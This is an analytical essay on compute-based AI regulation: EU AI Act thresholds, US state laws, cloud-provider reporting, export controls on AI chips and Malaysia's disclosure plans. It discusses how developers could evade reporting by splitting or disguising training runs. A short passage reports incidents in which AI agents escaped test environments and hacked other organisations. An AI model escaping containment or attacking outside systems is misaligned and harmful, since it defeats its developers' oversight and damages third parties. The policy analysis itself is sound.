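The Commission's treatment of distillation is more questionable. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. A developer could spend 5 × 10^25 operations on a large model, keep it for research, and release a distilled version trained with a tenth as much compute. The released model might have much of the larger one's ability and still be below the threshold. The Commission could designate it anyway, but it would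 first have to notice how capable the model was.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the threshold for a whole new model. If the original figure is secret and the modifying company cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company could therefore face a lower limit because the original developer kept its compute secret. The Commission accepts that few modifications are large enough to qualify at present. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards generally uses far too little compute to qualify.

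### How many models, and is anyone staying below?

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would make a model's systemic-risk status public but could leave its compute figure confidential. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public list and no official count of notifications.

Outsiders have to estimate which models have passed 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 that probably had, from about a dozen developers, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Many developers publish too little for either method of counting, so Epoch AI inferred the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, estimates made this way were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

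The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, had expected its strictest duties to cover only about five to 15 companies. Erben and colleagues would use compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10^25 no longer picks out so few, and raising it to 10^26 would do so only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

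If developers were avoiding the duty, we would expect a cluster of models just below 10^25 operations. Epoch AI mentions a few in that range, including Llama 3 70B and Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but Meta announced both in 2024, before the duty applied. Estimates of training compute can also be off by a factor of two, so outsiders could hardly tell a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations from one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached frontier abilities with less compute. But DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and strong reasons to economise, so its lower compute use is poor evidence that it was avoiding European law.

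There is no good evidence that developers are keeping training compute below 10^25 operations to avoid the EU's duties, and no data that would reliably reveal it. Leading developers seem unlikely to try, since they would have to train with a small fraction of their rivals' compute. A smaller company whose next model would land near the threshold has a stronger motive, because a modest cut in compute would free it from all the duties that come with crossing it.

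### An old threshold that nobody has changed

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware (ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

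The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months. The threshold appears not to have changed as of early December.

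In 2026, EU lawmakers passed the AI Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not change the notification duty. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* marks the Omnibus amendments and shows none to that article.

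The one advantage of delay in changing the threshold is that developers, who plan large training runs well ahead, know what to plan for. The delay burdens companies that are no longer close to the frontier and the officials who have to read their notifications. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36.

### The first months of enforcement

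For the first year, the Commission could not issue fines. Its AI Office received information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them, an approach it still prefers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most of the relevant developers had signed the Code of Practice, but Meta had not. Elon Musk's X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

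The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

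In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. It now plans formal proceedings against both, perhaps as early as December, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Act's research exemptions may protect the companies, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

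Compute notifications seem to have played little part in this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves, and officials could tell without a count of operations that both companies train frontier models. The threshold did help determine which legal duties the companies had. A notification would be more informative if it came from a frontier developer the Commission had never heard of.

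### California and New York: compute as a filter

Two American states also use compute thresholds in their AI laws, but they don't require developers to report compute. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish certain information when they release them. The heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using the models internally.

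Frontier developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. It was signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble California's law more closely.

These laws don't require a developer to tell either state that a training run is about to pass 10^26 operations. They use compute only to determine who must publish safety policies and report incidents. State officials therefore get less warning than the Commission, but the public learns more and can compare a company's published promises with its conduct. A small laboratory that borrowed enough computing power for one huge run would escape the heaviest duties in California, but it would face the full European duties if it put the model on the market.

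### Should the trigger be the model or the company?

California's revenue test goes partway towards basing legal duties on the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, June 2025). They suggested that duties could begin when a company's annual spending on AI research and development passes some large amount, such as $1 billion.

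One argument for a company-based rule is that the compute used in a single training run has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The more important argument is that risks come from decisions that affect all of a company's models at once, such as how to guard model weights, what staff may do with unreleased models, and whether anybody can stop a dangerous experiment. Some of these decisions matter before any model is on sale. The escapes of 2026 support this argument because they happened during testing. A company-based rule would also spare universities and start-ups that happen to train one large model, and the authority would not need to decide whether an updated model was a new one or how to count synthetic data.

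The number of frontier companies will probably also grow more slowly than the number of models. Epoch AI's 33 models came from only about a dozen developers, and a regulator with 36 evaluators could get to know a dozen companies fairly well.

A test based on company spending could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Cheaper training and distillation from another developer's model make this more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise the problem and are open to combining the company test with others, but a combined rule would bring back some of the difficulties of counting operations. Spending is not easy to measure either. A company could move research to an affiliate or a partner, and the same $1 billion buys more researchers in some countries than in others. A test of all AI spending could also cover a carmaker that works on self-driving cars but has no plans for a frontier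 model.

Under a company-based trigger, authorities would also lose the advance notice that the European duty gives them. They might know that a developer spends $5 billion a year on research without knowing that its largest training run starts next month. The law could avoid this by using spending to decide which companies are covered and requiring those companies to report large training runs. Officials would still need a compute figure, but an error in it would no longer determine whether a company had any safety duties.

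## Cloud providers as reporters on their customers

The European reporting duty and the abandoned American one both rely on developers to report their own compute use. But many developers rent their chips, and cloud providers record each customer's usage for billing. An authority that also collects the provider's figure can compare it with the developer's.

A cloud provider's billing records put an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done on its chips. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, but its provider charged it for 32,500 H100s over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations. The developer may have used the difference for experiments or for answering users' questions, or it may have halved the figure in its report. Officials cannot tell which from the bill alone, but they have a reason to ask. A provider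 can also identify a customer unknown to the authority. It can cut that customer off too, which a chip seller cannot do once the chips have shipped.

### A scheme modelled on banking

Banks must find out who their customers are before moving money for them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for US cloud providers, an idea Microsoft had already supported. It would apply to customers above a compute threshold, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The provider would find out who owns and runs the customer company and roughly what it wants the compute for. It would also count the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that it could finish its checks before the customer crossed it.

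The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers that matched a government profile of high risk, such as those on a US trade blacklist or with unclear sources of money. Another suggested warning sign was a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally need. This would flag every leading developer each time it moved to a new generation of models, which may be useful to know but is little evidence of wrongdoing.

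Egan and Heim mainly wanted to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. They preferred checks to a full rental ban. A ban would push those customers towards suppliers outside US control, whereas a US provider can see how much computing power they use and stop the service at any time.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expanded the idea into four tasks for providers: securing the models and data on their premises against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers told them, and enforcing rules by slowing or refusing service. They rated record-keeping as highly feasible because providers already do it. They rated security lower because ordinary measures would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.

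Enforcement by providers goes well beyond reporting. Heim and colleagues suggest, for instance, that before letting a customer start a very large run, a provider could demand proof that the customer had notified the government. A missing report would then block the run, and the duty would work much more like a licence requirement.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about its customers from operating the data center, even though it does not normally read their code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and described what a provider can learn this way.

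| Information | What it suggests | How easily a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Fairly easily, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the chips are working on one job, and what kind | With effort, and usually some waste |
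| Activity of the chips inside each server | Roughly how many operations they performed | With effort, and usually some waste |

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data with one another in regular bursts, while little passes between the cluster and the internet. A chatbot service has constant outside traffic, and its load rises and falls with the number of people using it. If a customer rents whole servers and installs all its own software, the provider sees less of what happens inside them but still controls the network.

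Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, a classifier distinguished AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were reportable training runs, and the software misjudged 5% of them all, it would raise about 50 false alarms and find nine or ten reportable runs. About five out of six alarms would be wrong.

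*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers customers who disguise training as inference or as work unrelated to AI. It starts from the fact that training, unlike inference, requires calculating how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations as running the data through the model. A customer can change how this looks from outside, but the chips must still do the extra work and draw the power for it. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends much of its training time producing answers for scoring, which is inference.

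Many newer chips, including the H100, have a protected area that could let a customer prove a fact the provider cannot see, such as which data the customer used for training, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this promising but untested in commercial use.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to requiring such reports, though only about foreigners. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was meant to stop hackers from renting American servers, attacking American targets and disappearing. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for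 reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two instructions in a draft rule. It would have required providers to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers and any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and a US provider would have had to drop any reseller that did not correct its faults within 30 days.

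Separately, a provider would have had to report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's training job could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. As under the export rules, deliberately avoiding that knowledge would have been no defence. The report would have had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, how the customer protected its model weights, and any breaches in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. BIS expected a report to take 20 minutes on average, which seems optimistic for questions that only the customer could answer.

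BIS had not said which models would count. It planned to publish the technical conditions later, possibly including a compute threshold, so companies had to comment without knowing how many training runs they would have to report. It estimated the yearly cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range was wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services, and it put the number of affected firms between 25 and 1,837.

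The penalties were much heavier than the $10,000 fine for violating the quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed for developers later that year. A provider could have faced a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $50 million rental, the fine could have reached $100 million. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. The draft also went beyond reporting by letting the Commerce Secretary restrict or forbid cloud accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in whole countries, if hackers had misused US services there.

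When the department first asked for comments in 2021, some companies objected that skilled attackers would get past any identity check, and others that foreign customers would move to non-American providers. BIS responded by letting each provider design its own procedures and by offering to exempt providers with a good anti-abuse programme from the identity checks, but not from the training reports. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, agreed with the aim but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

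These objections seem stronger against the identity checks than against the training reports. A hacker needs only a small server and a stolen credit card, but a company that wants thousands of advanced chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know who is paying. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for ordinary customers and thorough ones for the few that use enormous amounts of compute.

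Reports on foreign customers would also have caused trouble abroad. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report customers in allied countries to the governments of those countries, which would share some of the information.

As of early December 2026, BIS appears never to have issued a final version. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks. Customer checks have since returned as part of the November 2026 export rule on renting compute.

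### Splitting a run between three providers

Suppose the law makes every provider report a training run of 10^26 operations or more. A developer that wants to avoid a report divides such a run equally between three providers:

10^26 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25

A developer can split a job among cloud providers so that each sees only a third of the reporting threshold and has nothing to report. Bank customers do the same when they divide a large sum into small deposits, which is known as structuring.

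To finish in 90 days, the customer would need about 10,800 H100s, worth some $430 million, from each of the three providers. Each provider would know that it had a very large AI customer, but would not know about the shares supplied by the others.

Bigger runs are harder to hide by splitting them across providers. xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, would have needed five providers, and a run of 10^27 would need more than ten. Heim and colleagues doubt that a developer could find that many with enough chips, and BIS described the US market as dominated by four. Splitting therefore helps a developer just above the threshold more than one far ahead of everyone else.

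The developer could use the providers one after another, training for a month with the first, then saving the model and continuing with the second. Switching would face almost no technical obstacle, since the saved files for a model with 405 billion parameters might come to about 5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over an hour. But to finish in 90 days, the developer would need all 32,500 chips from each provider in turn. A provider that tracked the *rate* of use as well as the total could see that two more months at the same pace would take the run past the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring both for this reason.

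If the developer used all three providers at once, each would see only a third of the computing rate, but the sites would have to stay synchronized. In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, the adjustments total 810 gigabytes, which would take about 65 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. A training step on a cluster of this size usually takes only seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time.

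Newer methods such as DiLoCo reduce the waiting by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are combined. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines how far a well-funded developer could extend this method across many unreported sites with connections as slow as home internet. The periodic exchanges between sites leave a trace, because providers measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

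### Closing the gap, and what it costs in privacy

One remedy is to set a lower threshold for providers than for developers. If providers had to report at 10^25 operations, all three would report, and the developer would need more than ten providers to avoid being reported. However, officials would also receive the names and plans of many companies that are far from the frontier.

Regulators could instead require large customers to declare the total compute planned for each model and every provider they intend to use. If the declaration went only to the authority, providers would learn nothing about one another's business. A developer could lie, but a false declaration is easier to prosecute than an unusual set of contracts. US law takes a similar approach to bank customers by making structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to evade reporting, a crime in itself.

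With a common register, providers would regularly send the authority a total for each large customer, and officials would add up the totals of companies with the same owner, so the count would not depend on the customer's honesty. The three entries of 3.3 × 10^25 would then come to 10^26. This works only if the ownership checks are good, since the developer could rent through three shell companies. The register would also show who rents how much from whom across the industry, which is information that competitors and foreign spies would want.

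Even a correct total of a customer's compute across providers doesn't show how much went into a single training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A combined total of 10^26 could therefore be one reportable run, or a run a third of that size plus many experiments. To tell these apart, each provider has to recognise what its own chips are doing. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that split runs are detectable, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that their argument fails if customers can disguise training at each site.

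Providers could also compare customer lists directly, using cryptographic methods that let two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. This would keep the data away from the government, but plenty of businesses use more than one cloud for ordinary reasons, so the comparison would identify many innocent customers. It could also break competition law. Egan and Heim are somewhat reassured that US antitrust agencies have accepted information-sharing about cyberattacks, but they still want official guidance first. Their caution seems right, because providers compete with one another and sometimes with their own customers.

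*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) offers a more technical answer. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the training run they were working on, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer cannot lower its chance of being caught by spreading the work over more chips. In a simple version of the argument, snapshots occur at random, *f* times per chip per day. If a run takes *W* chip-days in total and uses *n* chips, the expected number of chips holding a snapshot from it is

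n × (1 − e^(−f × W / n)).

This number rises with *n*. For the run above, with *W* at 2.925 million and an average of one snapshot per chip every 100 days, about 19,300 of 32,500 chips would hold a snapshot. With three times as many chips, each working for a third of the time, about 25,300 would, so splitting the run makes it slightly easier to find. But inspectors would need access to chips at every provider. This remedy is also the most demanding for customers, who would have to accept that rented chips keep traces of their models.

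### What banks have learned

Banks' experience suggests that reporting by intermediaries depends heavily on enforcement. US banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the duty until 1985 and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports increased sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. The work is also expensive, with US financial institutions spending an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

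Penalties can lead providers to file too many reports as well as too few. Suppose a report costs $100 to prepare and failing to file a required one always brings a fine of $250,000. A provider that cares only about money would then file whenever it sees more than a one in 2,500 chance that the report is required, so nearly all of its reports could be useless to the people who read them.

Compute is less exposed to this problem than banking because so few customers rent chips by the thousand that an authority could read a report on each one. The danger grows if the authority lowers the threshold to catch split training runs, or relies on software that raises many false alarms. BIS does not seem to have worked out how much reading it was taking on. It assumed 500 notifications, each needing two officials for ten hours, and put the cost at $409,200, but at the hourly wage it used, the total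 should have been about $1.02 million.

### Developers without a landlord

Cloud providers can report only on their customers, but companies such as Google and Meta train models on their own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing division, but the provider and developer would then be the same firm, so the provider's figures would no longer be an independent check on the developer's. They suggest inspections and whistleblower protections instead. The problem is milder when a provider has invested billions in a separate developer, but the provider still gains when that developer moves quickly, and so has little reason to report it.

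Colocation is easier to overlook. The owner of a data centre rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. The owner does not sell computing time and may not know which chips are in the racks.

The 2024 draft rule would have required an American company to report if it trained a model for a foreign customer on servers it kept in someone else's building. If the foreign customer had installed its own servers there, apparently nobody would have had to report, because the building's owner offered no computing service. The owner would still have known how much electricity the customer used.

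## Reports as a condition for receiving chips: the US remote-access rule and Malaysia's response

The American reporting rules drafted in 2024 relied on penalties for companies that failed to file. The rule on renting compute that took effect on November 19, 2026 instead bans certain shipments of AI chips unless BIS grants a licence, but lets some sellers ship without one if they report to BIS. A seller who skips the report loses this exemption, so shipping the chips without a licence becomes illegal.

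### What the rule bans

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre abroad that the sender knows will give companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. BIS will decide applications case by case.

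Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Sellers must now find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping. Previously, a seller who knew little about its customers' customers was fairly safe unless it had deliberately avoided finding out, but that ignorance can now make a sale illegal.

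Data centres may also have to check their customers' customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or merely supplies them. On a literal reading, the rule could cover a data centre in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H100s to a French start-up, if the start-up sold a chatbot to a Chinese retailer. The data centre would have to ask the start-up who its customers are, and existing contracts may give it no right to do so.

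The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, even if nobody has moved them. Whoever possesses the chips needs the licence, including a company that had no part in importing them.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at February 17, 2027, and note that applying by then is not enough. This part of the rule covers centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power, which it does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that this probably includes anything above 12 million TPP, but an operator just below that figure cannot be sure of being exempt.

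### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

For a chip that earns its rating on 16-bit numbers, dividing TPP by 16 gives its speed in trillions of operations per second. Twelve million TPP is therefore 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak speed, or 3 × 10^17 at 40% utilisation. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations, the European threshold for notifying a model, would take

10^25 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days.

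The table compares this with two earlier American thresholds. The first comes from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has now formally repealed it. The second is the cluster threshold in President Biden's executive order.

| Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | Rough cost of the chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
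|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | 760 | $30 million | 386 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule allowance, 2025 | 1,700 | $68 million | 172 days |
| Cluster reports, 2023 | 101,000 | $4 billion | 3 days |

The new threshold is about 133 times lower than the one for clusters. Newer hardware reaches it with even fewer chips. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s are enough.

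A company could not train a frontier model with 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok-3's would take nearly 49 years. But BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models that could support foreign armed forces and intelligence services, and 760 H100s can run a finished model for a great many users. They could also complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 39 days.

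The low threshold also makes it harder to split a large job between providers. A Chinese developer that wanted 20,000 H100s without anyone needing a licence would have to spread them over at least 27 data centres that were not "linked", each below 12 million TPP. The rule defines linked centres as those that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including over digital connections, so a training run across all 27 might well link them.

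TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for one week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it but can do 18 times as much computing. The 2024 draft rule for cloud providers would have avoided this problem by having them report the number of operations.

The rule also doesn't make clear whose computing power a data centre should add together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s in the same building, each has access to about 3.2 million TPP, but the total is 15.8 million.

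A data centre below 12 million TPP may still need a licence. BIS now says that a 2023 control already required one if a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, a centre with 300 H100s that rents 200 of them to one Chinese company would need a licence, even though it is far below the new threshold.

### What sellers report each month

A separate part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up with forbidden users: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced AI chips to these countries now requires a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Sellers are exempt if the recipient or end user is a US company or has a US parent, but must then file monthly reports.

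The seller files the report, not the company that receives the chips, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. The National Law Review (2026) lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
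- the detailed export classification of the product;
- its name and stock number;
- its TPP;
- the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

With these figures, BIS can multiply TPP by quantity to keep a running total for each company and country. For example, a shipment of 1,000 B200s to an American cloud provider in Malaysia would add 36 million TPP. Companies that resell chips abroad or transfer them within one of the five countries must also report. Their reports are useful because these transactions may never pass through US customs, where exporters already file shipment details.

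The reports cover shipments, so BIS will not learn from them whether the chips are running, what customers pay, or how many operations a training run has used. "Additional end users" might include some large tenants, but the list does not clearly cover everyone who rents the chips, and the seller often would not know who the renters are. Most of the contents are already on the seller's invoice, so the reports should cost little to prepare.

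The exemption gives US companies an advantage over local ones. An American cloud provider in Johor can receive chips as soon as its supplier is ready to ship them, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to decide. However, the American provider still has to monitor its customers. WilmerHale notes that the rule on serving Chinese companies also applies to data centres run by US firms.

Sellers can avoid the data-centre licence by filing another report. Chinese companies may rent any amount of compute if they use it only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. The seller has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks it made on the customer.

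This is closer to a true compute report, because it covers what the customer does with the chips. It would be easy to abuse, since the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Measuring power use and network traffic might reveal the change in use, but the rule does not seem to require it. Katten advise checking that the exemption is available, because BIS says in its introduction to the rule that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

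### Lists of remote users for chips sold to China

BIS had set a similar condition in January 2026, when it began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. If an applicant does not provide the required certifications, BIS still presumes that it will refuse.

Besides the sales figures and laboratory tests, the rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the seller to list any intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The seller must get the names from the buyer or anyone else in the deal who knows them. It must also describe to BIS the buyer's customer checks and the physical security at the site.

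If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller has to verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Most compute rules do not track a model after training ends, but this condition restricts who can receive its weights, at least on paper. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it would need cooperation inside China to see where the weights had gone.

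BIS expected the change to bring 100 more applications a year and a total of 28.3 more hours of paperwork. That is 17 minutes per application, too little time for a company to document American supply, foundry capacity, customer screening and building security.

The results so far give little support to the expectation that more information leads to stricter decisions. Licensing records showed that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, a single cluster of all 150,000 would exceed the 2023 reporting threshold by about half.

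None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals may have been reasonable given what officials knew at the time, but outsiders can hardly judge because they have not seen the lists of users. They know the totals only because the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records.

### What nobody could see at Megaspeed

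Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. It says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, but members of Congress criticised it for not acting sooner. On November 23, 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

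Whatever the investigation finds, Nvidia's sales records could not show whether the chips it sold to Megaspeed stayed in a Malaysian data centre, served a Chinese customer from there, or were shipped to China. Megaspeed was in the best position to know who used its computing power, but it had no general duty to tell the US government. Even a complete list of its customers might not have settled whether it had broken the law, because BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power, unlike smuggling chips, did not count as an export.

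The US government had a similar gap in its figures. After it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies could apparently ship advanced chips to the foreign offices of Chinese firms. When the Commerce Department announced about a year later that these shipments required a licence, it was unclear how many chips companies had already shipped, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

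The new monthly reports would not have given BIS the information it lacked about Megaspeed, because they cover deliveries to US-owned companies, which worry BIS least. Megaspeed is Singaporean, so a seller would now need a licence to supply it. BIS could use the licence application to ask about customers before the chips left the factory.

### Malaysia writes its own disclosure rules

On November 12, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. But by late November, Malaysian agencies were checking the company.

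Johari also announced that Malaysia would legally require companies planning to build a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they were importing. They would also have to disclose how much electricity they used, which officials could compare with the number of chips. He said this would help ensure that restricted chips stayed in Malaysia instead of being sold on.

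The announcement came four days before BIS released its rule, so the rule cannot have prompted it. But pressure from Washington over smuggling had been building for some time, and the rule adds to it. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing under US export controls. Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres made up RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investments it approved between January and September 2026.

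Malaysia's planned duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data centre full of Chinese-made chips would have nothing to declare, and if the US changed its list of controlled chips, the Malaysian duty would presumably change too. The plan is better suited to reassuring the US as a supplier than to measuring how much AI computing happens in Malaysia, which would require counting every large collection of chips, whoever made them.

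The ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China, the information the US rule depends on. An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that this was understandable, since operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had promised them confidentiality. Colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The analyst thought the first priority should be a secure channel for confidential reports.

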